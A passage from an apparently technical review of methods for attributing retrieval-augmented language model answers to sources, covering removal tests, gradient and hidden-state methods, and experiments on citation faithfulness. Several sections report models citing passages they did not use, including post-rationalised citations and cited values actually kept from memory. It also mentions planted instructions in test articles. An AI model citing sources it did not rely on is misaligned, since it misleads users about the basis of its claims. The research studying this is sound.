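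MIRAGE, from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, removes all the documents at once. It first finds the answer tokens that depend on them, by measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the documents:

$$m_i = \text{KL}\big(P^i_{\text{ctx}}\,\|\,P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}\big)$$

Without any labelled examples to set a threshold, it keeps the tokens whose $m_i$ is more than one standard deviation above the answer's average. For each of these tokens, it looks up the token $y_i'$ that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then uses gradients to find the words in the documents that favour the actual token over that alternative:

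$$a_{ij} = \big\|\nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y_i')\big)\big\|$$

In one example, the model writes "smaller" where it would otherwise have written "PC", and the gradients point to "few" in the first document. MIRAGE keeps either the highest-scoring 5% of document words or the top three, and cites the documents they come from.

This takes two ordinary runs plus a backward pass through the network for each selected token. Only the first step is a removal test, because the gradients reflect only tiny changes to the input, and deleting a document can have a very different effect.

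### Agreement with labels and with removal effects

Researchers have judged these methods in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some compare the chosen passages with those people have marked as supporting the answer. Others remove the chosen passages and measure the effect on the answer.

Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on a dataset in which people had judged whether a document supports an answer, with questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. MIRAGE agreed with the people 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the researchers set its threshold using 142 labelled examples. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, agreed with them 84.2% of the time after a translation program put everything into English.

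The entailment model has no access to the model that wrote the answer, so its score can't measure what influenced that answer. The two methods' nearly equal agreement with people therefore shows that influential documents and supporting documents are often the same, but not that MIRAGE found the documents the model used.

Qi and colleagues had no human labels for longer answers to questions from a Reddit forum, so they used an entailment model as the judge. On answers by the Zephyr model, MIRAGE scored an F1 of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations. The gap was much smaller on Llama 2's answers, where MIRAGE scored 27.6 and the model's own citations scored 26.0.

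The MIRAGE paper also describes an answer claiming that entering a code prevents false alarms. A retrieved document says only that the code stops the siren after someone has set it off. The entailment model and the answering model's own citation both linked the claim to this document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. MIRAGE was right in the sense that the document doesn't support the claim. One would have to remove the document to learn whether it had still prompted the mistake.

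Li and colleagues also checked whether the sentence with the highest ARC-JSD score was among those that people had marked as supporting in three question sets. They report an average accuracy gain of about 10.7% over other methods, including ContextCite and MIRAGE. But when a model answers from memory, the supporting sentence has no effect on the answer, so a perfect measure of influence would not match the labels.

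Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in the same two ways as AT2, by deleting the highest-scoring sentences (here one, three or five) and by predicting the effects of random removals. They used two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of two question sets and a collection of news articles to summarise. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. When only the top sentence was deleted, it could at best match leave-one-out, which by definition picks the sentence whose removal causes the largest fall.

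Liu and colleagues compared their shortcuts with the large model's own leave-one-out scores. That is the right test for an approximation, but it means AttriBoT shares any weakness of leave-one-out.

Planting text provides another check, because researchers then know what should have influenced the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles, such as an order to begin the answer with a particular phrase. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases. Two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each, and one of these included only attacks that had worked.

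In one of the failures, a model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The researchers counted this as a miss, but the model refused even without the planted text, because of the subject, so the method seems to have found the real cause. An auditor looking for poisoned documents would want to find both planted text and original text that causes a refusal, but couldn't tell from the top score alone which one the method had found.

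### Necessary and sufficient passages

Leave-one-out measures whether a passage was necessary for the answer, while keeping only that passage measures whether it was sufficient. The invented log-probabilities below show why both are useful.

| Situation | All passages | Without A | Only A | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A states the answer | −0.2 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| A and B both state the answer | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
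| A and B each contain half of it | −0.2 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.5 |
| The model knows the answer already | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If A and B both state the answer, each has a leave-one-out score of only 0.1, because the model can still get the answer from the other. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.3, so the low individual scores don't show that the model used neither passage. The scores are also low if the model knew the answer from training. A run without any passages distinguishes the two cases. Sufficiency alone doesn't, because a model that already knows the answer will give it a high probability whichever passage it reads.

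*SelfCite* (2025) uses necessity and sufficiency as a reward for training a model to write citations. If $E$ is the set of sentences that the model cites, necessity is the fall in the answer's log-probability when $E$ is missing, and sufficiency is how well the log-probability holds up when only $E$ remains. When we add the two, the term for the full input cancels:

$$\log p(R \mid Q, E) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus E)$$

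In the table, citing A earns 2.0 if only A states the answer. If A and B each contain half of the answer, citing A alone earns nothing and citing both earns 2.3, so the reward favours citing the complete evidence. It also favours citing both copies of a duplicated fact. If the model can already answer without the sources, no citation earns anything. The training needs no human labels because the rewards are calculated from the model's own probabilities.

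Random removal handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does. Suppose the logit is 2 if at least one of two copies is present, and −2 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, while ContextCite's linear formula, without the penalty, gives each a score of 2. The formula's predicted logits are still wrong in every case, at 3 with both copies, 1 with one and −1 with none.

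With more copies of a fact, the random removals may never leave out all of them at once. Only one random version in 32 omits all of five copies, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs does. Every run would then contain the fact, and the scores would show no dependence on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest testing it on a few extra removals before trusting the scores.

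When a fact appears in two passages, every sentence can get a very low ARC-JSD score. Li and colleagues take such scores to mean that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant, and they suggest telling the user that no evidence passage was used. Because search systems often return several pages that repeat one another, this message could appear when the evidence is strongest.

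Even without duplicates, a low score is weak evidence that the model answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared ten attribution methods and found that leave-one-out was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing answers based on memory from those based on the passages.

### Altered inputs and fixed answers

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. If the answer to a question about San Francisco then changes, the deleted sentence gets a high score partly because its removal created a false statement about John. Replacing the sentence with a placeholder avoids some of these problems, but the model may not have been trained on text with such placeholders.

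ContextCite's inputs are even stranger, because about half of the sentences are missing. A model may handle such fragments differently from the complete text, in which case the scores reflect its average behaviour over fragments rather than its behaviour on the original input. Removing whole passages is probably less disruptive than removing sentences, since most passages make sense alone, but it gives less precise results.

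Scoring a fixed answer can also hide a passage's indirect influence. In another of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A method that scores the second sentence keeps the first in place, so the model can work out the age from its own words. Removing the passage with the birth year then hardly affects the second sentence's score, although the age came from that passage.

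Both difficulties may explain a result from Li and colleagues. Asked when the person who was part of the Swedish pop group Ratata was born, the model answered that Mauro Scocco, who was part of Ratata, was born on September 11, 1962. The sentence with Scocco's birth date scored 18.64. The sentence saying that he fronted Ratata, which tells a reader whose birthday to look up, scored only 0.11. Another sentence mentions that Scocco went solo after Ratata, so it can still connect him to the group when the first is removed. The fixed answer also contains his name, so the model doesn't have to work out who is meant before giving the date.

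In an example about a grocery chain, the model's answer repeated both facts that the question required, and the two sentences containing them scored 6.73 and 6.14. The result of a removal test can therefore depend on how much of its evidence the model writes out. Only the relative sizes of these scores are meaningful. The divergence can't exceed 1 bit per token, but the paper gives a score of 41.86 for the 22-character answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", so the printed scores must be on some other scale.

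### Letting the model answer again

Leave-one-out, ContextCite and ARC-JSD all need the model's probabilities for a given text, and MIRAGE also needs access to the model's weights. The provider of a closed model may return only the finished answer. An auditor can still remove a passage, ask the question again and compare the two answers.

Comparing the answers a model gives with and without a passage can miss an effect that a leave-one-out score detects. For example, if a model always writes the most probable word and removing a passage lowers that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same, but the leave-one-out score is 0.41, the drop in the word's natural log probability. When the answer does change, comparing answers also shows what the model would have written without the passage, which the leave-one-out score does not.

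Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, took this approach because their software didn't provide token probabilities. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model ten retrieved documents, removed each in turn and scored the change in the output:

$$\phi(r_i) = 0.8\,\Delta a(r_i) + 0.2\,\Delta c(r_i)$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the share of all distinct words in the two answers that appear in only one of them, and $\Delta c$ is the same measure for the sets of cited documents. They then compared these scores with the model's citations. The table shows their results for the question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?", which the model answered correctly.

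| Cited by the model? | Influence by their measure | Number of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Low | 1 |
| No | High | 7 |
| No | Low | 1 |

The model cited exactly the two passages that HotpotQA lists as supporting the answer, so checking the citations alone would have found nothing wrong. Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the citation-influence gap. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the model more likely to answer that the two men were American.

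The scores don't support that reading very well. The average over the ten documents was 0.97 and the maximum is 1, so even the lowest score must have been at least about 0.65. Removing the cited document with "low" influence therefore changed the output a great deal. The threshold for that label is the median of the ten scores or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, so the label describes the document only in relation to the others.

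An average of 0.97 also means that the old and new answers had almost no words in common, whichever document was removed. For a yes-or-no question, this suggests that the score mostly reflected changes in wording. If "Yes" became "Both were American", the score would be at its maximum even though the meaning was the same. Comparing meanings instead of words would avoid this problem, and removing an irrelevant document several times would show how much the wording varies even when no relevant evidence is missing.

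This is also the only question for which they report removals. In their main evaluation of 7,405 questions, the model answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations had an average F1 of 71.6% against the labelled documents. They did not run removals in that evaluation because each question would have needed about 11 runs. We therefore don't know how often the documents their system cites differ from the ones that influenced its answer.

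## Do a model's citations name the passages it used?

Most people who use a retrieval system never run a removal test and rely instead on the citations next to the answer. But Wallat and colleagues point out that some systems write the answer first and then search for passages that support it. A citation found this way can't show how the model reached the answer, because the model may never have had the passage in its input.

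Other systems have the model write citations alongside its answer, choosing from the passages it received. These citations may name the passages the model used, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Researchers have tested this by copying words into a passage the model hadn't cited, changing facts in the passages, and altering the model's internal vectors.

### Planting words from the answer

If a model picks its citations by looking for passages that contain the words of its answer, copying those words into another passage should get that passage cited. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text. The model received five Wikipedia passages for each question and marked the words in its answer that each citation covered, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor Penguin". The researchers then added one of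 these phrases to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase alone gives a reader no reason to believe the answer.

The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The 12% figure counts only cases where the new answer repeated the old phrase, which happened only 63% to 70% of the time.

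Wallat and colleagues found that planting a phrase in a passage led the model to cite that passage 57% of the time. They conclude that models post-rationalise up to 57% of citations, which goes too far because ordinary passages don't contain planted phrases. They also concede that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with one citation. This model doesn't mark the words a citation covers, so from each sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most letters in total.

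In one case, researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in "Batman: The Dark Knight". The model answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the input.

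Counting such cases isn't enough, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without planting:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{not planted})$$

The second term is zero for retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. Without the four words, the input is the same as the original, and the model always chooses the most probable next word, so it writes the same answer with the same citations. On the three datasets that use Wikipedia, the effect was 14.0% of claims (Natural Questions), 9.1% (QAMPARI) and 14.8% (HAGRID). On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, it was 2.9%. Nobody knows why the effect is so much smaller on RAGTruth. The source of the text may not be the reason, because RAGTruth's answers are also longer.

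When Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words, the effect fell to between 2.1% and 10.8%. This test needed new control runs because the substituted passage might attract citations even without the planted words. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models they tested.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers chose these passages because they were already cited, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited the passage somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which would wrongly suggest widespread post-rationalisation if there were no control. When the researchers counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the planted words, the effect was 10.6% to 19.7%, though on three of the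 datasets this rests on few questions. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the planted phrase itself, so their 55% may not be inflated in the same way, but they ran no control.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, but on QAMPARI the rate is closer to one in eleven. More seriously, as they point out, the edit makes the planted passage partly state the claim. The cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, and the edited version also names Heath Ledger as playing someone. It is a worse source than the article about Ledger, but a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably treat it as a source. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how many of their cases fit this reading.

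A moved citation shows that matching words influence which passage the model cites, but it is much weaker evidence that the first citation was false. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and cited the article for that reason, then switched when a second passage contained the same words. It may even have copied the name from the cartoon summary in the second run, in which case the new citation also names a passage it used.

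A citation that doesn't move can still be unfaithful. Planted words would rarely change the citations of a model that post-rationalises carefully and always picks the passage that best supports its answer. The share of citations that move is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share that are unfaithful.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

Some newer systems are trained by reinforcement learning to search, read and answer, and are rewarded mainly when their final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three of these, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each agent followed the planted words than the Qwen model did.

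| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

None of the agents shows a clear improvement. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only R-Search's increase on RAGTruth is statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 4.8 points). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

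The result makes sense because the rewards don't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage. But the agents normally decide what to search for over several turns, and here they received five fixed passages. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates on that dataset are partly based on different questions. The test doesn't address whether an agent's written reasoning fits the evidence it found.

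### Changing a fact in every passage

Planting leaves the original evidence in place. Researchers can test whether the answer itself came from memory by replacing a fact in the passages with a false one and asking the question again.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced this method for models that answer from a single passage. In one example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan. Asked whom the United States had fought, the model still answered "Germany". They took only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured how often it kept that answer:

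$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model repeats the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share in which it gives the substitute. If a model repeats the original in 20% of cases, gives the substitute in 50% and writes something else in 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29.

On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from less than 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) later found that models that read several passages still gave the memorised answer in 2% to 15% of cases after researchers altered all the evidence.

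Abbas and colleagues turned this into a test of citations. They gave six models 800 questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. When the answer and the passages contained the same date or number, they replaced it in every passage. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model then reported the new value, and as coming from memory if it repeated the old one. They discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the answer contained neither value.

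For example, they changed the date in passages about the film "Smokey and the Bandit" to 1952. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of those passages. The table gives the results, with the last two columns showing how often the sentence containing the value had a citation.

| Model | Kept the remembered value | 95% interval | Cited, from memory | Cited, from passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
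| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models kept the remembered value more often, though the differences among the three largest are uncertain. Llama kept it almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so the model family matters too.

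The four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the values they had kept from memory, about as often as for values they took from the passages. A citation therefore gives a reader almost no information about where the value came from. In the altered runs, a careful reader would notice that the cited passage has a different date. In ordinary use, the passage has the same date as the answer, so a citation for a remembered value would look correct.

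In 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave both the planted value and the one it remembered, and objected to the source. Neither of the two labels describes this behavior. Asked when the last season of "Jersey Shore" aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates in the passages seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues count all 140 cases as answers from the passages. Without them, the model's rate would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%.

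Human judges often disagreed with that choice. Three non-authors judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority view matched the automatic label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, they thought the answer came from memory, while the rule attributed it to the passages. Most of those answers gave the planted value while objecting to it.

### Leftover titles and distant dates

An earlier version of the experiment produced much higher rates. Abbas and colleagues had changed the dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore contain the year 2029, and a model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title. Human judges exposed the mistake when they disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of the unchanged titles.

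The corrected version also changes titles and excludes cases where the question contains the value. The table shows the rates for the conditions that Abbas and colleagues measured both ways. ASQA is their main question set, and ELI5 questions need longer explanations.

| Model | Questions | Corrected rate | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
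| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% |

The last two corrected rates are based on only four and three cases, because few answers in those sets contain a date or number that the researchers could change.

The rate also depended on how far they moved the date. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years away, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. The smaller model's rate also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

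The number of answers the test assigns to memory depends on how far the replacement date is from the original. But the model wrote its original answer before anyone chose a replacement date, so this distance can't affect where that answer came from. The test therefore can't measure whether the original answer came from memory or from a passage. Abbas and colleagues accept that their rate is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence, since a model that read 1977 in a passage may still reject 1952 because of what it remembers.

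The test can also make the opposite error. After one edit, a model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967. Because the model was following the altered passage, the test counts the claim as coming from the passages. But the model may have written the real date from memory before the edit.

### Why checking for support misses the problem

Editing passages and generating new answers is too slow for everyday use, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a way to identify claims from memory without doing this. They compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

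Suppose two claims from memory have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three from the passages have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The claim from memory has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare claims from memory are, which matters when someone has to act on the scores.

The usual check on citations is an entailment model, which judges whether a passage supports a claim. Its average AUROC over the six models was 0.51, and three other entailment models did little better. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model that already has an answer picks a passage that agrees with it. The passage then supports the claim whether or not the claim came from it.

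That is a good reason to expect entailment checks to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this experiment's result, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers, none of the 35 remembered values appeared in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited values from passages did. An accurate entailment model should have detected the contradiction, but the one used here gave claims from memory a higher average support score than claims from passages, 0.329 against 0.214.

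The entailment model also missed a changed date when the rest of the passage fitted the claim. A program that compared the dates would have caught nearly all of these cases, but it would not help with ordinary citations, where the dates agree.

### What the model knew and what it used

The other methods use the model's own probabilities. The table groups them by what they measure and gives their average AUROC over the six models. Abbas and colleagues ran the published system for ContextCite but wrote their own versions of the other measures.

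| What the method compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predictions at the disputed value, with and without all passages | 0.79 |
| Probability of the whole sentence, with and without all passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or keeping particular passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Support for the claim in the passages, by entailment | 0.51 |

Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite, which estimates each source's influence by removing sources at random, on one model, where it scored 0.51. Dates that appear in several passages may partly explain this score. They also argue that removal doesn't show which passage the model took a value from, since a passage can make a value more likely without being its source.

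The best methods use only the model's probabilities at the position of the disputed value. Suppose a model gives "1977" as a film's year a probability of 0.6 without any passages and 0.9 with them. For another film, it gives the right year a probability of 0.01 without passages and 0.9 with them. The passages raise the natural log-probability by 0.4 in the first case and by 4.5 in the second, so the method ranks the first claim as more likely to come from memory. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens this signal because most of the other words have little to do with the date.

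Both years have a probability of 0.9 when the passages are present, so that number alone can't distinguish them. Consistent with this, signals measured only with the passages in the input were no better than chance on five of the six models.

The score of 0.79 also overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers knew which value to examine. A working system would have to check every number in the answer. Checking every number lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

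Even with the right position, the method mainly measures whether the model could produce the value without any passages. Abbas and colleagues divided that model's claims on this basis.

| Could the model produce the value unaided? | Kept the remembered value | Followed the altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 29 | 191 |
| No | 6 | 199 |

Flagging every claim that the model could have produced unaided would catch 29 of the 35 claims that the test assigns to memory, but 191 of the 220 flags would be wrong because the model usually followed the passages. The AUROC was only 0.65 among these 220 claims, against 0.81 among claims that the model could not have produced unaided.

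Claims from memory are also rare, which makes a moderately good ranking hard to use. If a missed claim and a false alarm are equally costly, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. On no model did the share exceed 45%. If a missed claim is $c$ times as costly as a false alarm, the required share falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

With a threefold penalty, one correct flag in four would be enough. The method then reduced the total penalty by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by less than 8% for each of the others.

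Abbas and colleagues didn't test any method that reads attention weights or hidden states, so their results don't show that such methods fail. The source tracker that Kahardipraja and colleagues built from attention heads was much better at separating the two origins, but its tests also relied on passages that contradict the model's memory.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to study documents that might agree with what a model remembers. They compared each model's hidden-state vectors with and without a document in the input, and tried to tell from the difference whether the document was old enough to have been in the training data. Across nine models, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95. This method too detects what a model may know, and Yu and colleagues say that it doesn't identify the source of any particular answer. A model that saw a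 document in training can still take an answer from the copy in its input.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a lack of large, controlled datasets that separate a model's use of memory from its use of passages. Building one is hard because researchers can't label the source of an answer when the passage and the model's memory agree.

Activity in the parts of a network that recall facts isn't a reliable warning sign of a hallucinated citation either. *FACTUM* (2026), which uses four internal scores to detect such citations in long reports, found that strong activity in the feed-forward layers helps a model cite correctly. Basu and colleagues had found that answers from memory depend more on those layers.

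### How a model decides to add a citation

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a network that produce citations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a simple question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and a one-sentence document. In one run the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and in the other it was an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

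The researchers wrote the start of the answer themselves ("The capital of Uganda is"). They then measured whether the model preferred to open a bracket for a citation or to end the sentence with a full stop. Using activation patching between the two runs, they calculated how much of the difference each internal vector accounted for:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

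Here $d$ is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. If $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the unrelated one, a vector that raises the −4 to −2 scores 2/8, or 0.25.

An important signal begins at the word "Uganda" in the document, where the first feed-forward layer adds information to the word's vector. The model then passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but swapping the vector at its "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that this vector marks the country as one that the document mentions.

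Many attention heads and feed-forward layers then contribute to the decision to cite. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but no single head could produce most of that preference. This suggests that the model cites only when several conditions hold at once, including that the document and the question mention the same thing.

Van Dort and Heuss found that the vector at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive for the citation, although signals from earlier words come together there. They had expected it to be crucial, because if a model cites a document because it took the answer from there, the decision to cite should depend strongly on how it represents that answer. They suggest that the model may choose its citation by a simple matching rule that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

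The Heath Ledger example fits this idea, because the cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker and Batman, as the question did. The idea also fits the finding that planted words attracted more citations in passages retrieved for the question than in passages retrieved for a different question. But those results come from another model, and they don't show that it uses the same mechanism.

Van Dort and Heuss also scaled the outputs of the components they had identified. Multiplying these outputs by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Scaling down another set of components removed 9 of 13 citations of irrelevant documents. The first result is good evidence that citing is partly separate from answering.

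The separation isn't complete. On HotpotQA, which needs several documents, the same kind of amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. It also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the components must do more than add citation brackets.

The evidence for a shallow rule is weaker than the evidence that the components matter. The relevant document mentions Uganda and gives its capital, while the unrelated one does neither. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would help distinguish name matching from a check that the document answers the question. The patching experiments also used a single sentence pattern, one document at a time and an answer that the researchers had started. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model finds the answer, so they couldn't test how much that process overlaps with the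 decision to cite.

### Asking for the source afterwards

A person can also ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studies how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer that question. When given the document "The capital of France is Paris", the models answer "Paris" and report the document as the source. When given an unrelated document, they still answer "Paris" but report their own knowledge as the source.

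A model stores vectors for all the text it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. Afendulev and colleagues changed these stored vectors after the models had answered but before asking them about the source. Removing the document's vectors or replacing them with another document's never changed the models' reports about the source. The models could quote the replacement document, so they had access to it but didn't base their reports on it.

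They then took two runs with the same question and answer and swapped the vectors of that text between them. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" with an unrelated document was given the vectors from a run with the supporting document. In every case they tested, the model's report changed to match the run that supplied the vectors. The report therefore depends on traces the model left while answering, which is more than one would expect of a citation from van Dort and Heuss's matching rule.

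Those traces may record only that a relevant document was available. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report, so their success rates don't measure how often reports are accurate. They also found that adjusting the same features while the model was writing its answer could change whether it used the document or its memory. This links the traces to the model's choice of source, but the effect was weaker and depended on the prompt. When the document says that Paris is the capital of France, which the model already knows, the model reports using the document, and the experiment can't show whether that report is true.

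## Why does knowing the items used not show how they were combined?

Even a complete and accurate list of the statements a model used doesn't show what the model did with them, because the same statements can lead to different answers. For example, suppose the statements are "Ann arrived before Bo" and "Bo arrived before Cy". A reader needs both to work out that Ann arrived first, because the first statement alone leaves open whether Cy came before Ann. The reader needs the same two statements to work out that Cy arrived last.

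This matters most when the answer is wrong. If a model wrongly answers that Cy was first, its list of evidence may still contain exactly the right items, and an auditor who checks only the list will find no error. Likewise, the memory network was wrong about the triangle and the red square even though all of its attention fell on the two sentences it needed.

### One set of attention weights, three answers

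Sukhbaatar and colleagues' memory network has readable attention weights, but it combines the sentences elsewhere, in the running vector $u$ and the matrix $W$ that scores the answer words.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each sentence's content vector has six numbers, two for each person. A person's "left" number is 1 if their name is to the left of the word "before", and their "right" number is 1 if it is to the right. The network gives each sentence a weight of 0.5.

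| | Ann left | Ann right | Bo left | Bo right | Cy left | Cy right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann arrived before Bo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bo arrived before Cy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that the question vector favours none of the names. The answer then depends only on how $W$ combines each person's two numbers.

| Rule in $W$ | Score for Ann | Score for Bo | Score for Cy | Answer |
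|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left minus right | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Ann |
| Right minus left | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Cy |
| Left plus right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Bo |

Three networks with these matrices would have identical attention weights, but one would correctly answer who was first, another who was last, and the third who came in between. Anyone who can see $W$ can work out the rule only because the example gives every number a meaning. The numbers in a trained network don't come with such labels. Most of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' models used vectors of 20 or 50 numbers, and a single word can affect all of them.

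The example needs separate networks because the simplest version of the model can't answer both "Who was first?" and "Who was last?" with the same attention weights. In that version the score is $Wu + Wo$, where $u$ is the question's vector and $o$ is everything the model has read. With the same weights, $Wo$ is the same for both questions, so changing the question shifts each name's score by a fixed amount, whatever the story. No fixed shift can turn "first" into "last" for every possible order of arrival. A single network would have to attend differently for the two questions, and a reader could see that difference. The larger version, which sets negative numbers to zero between hops, doesn't have this limit, because the question can affect which numbers become zero.

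### What the scores for two items leave out

Removal tests have a similar problem. Let $v$ be 1 if a model gives its original answer and 0 if it doesn't. With two passages there are four possible inputs, and the table shows four ways an answer might depend on the passages.

| Situation | No passages | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
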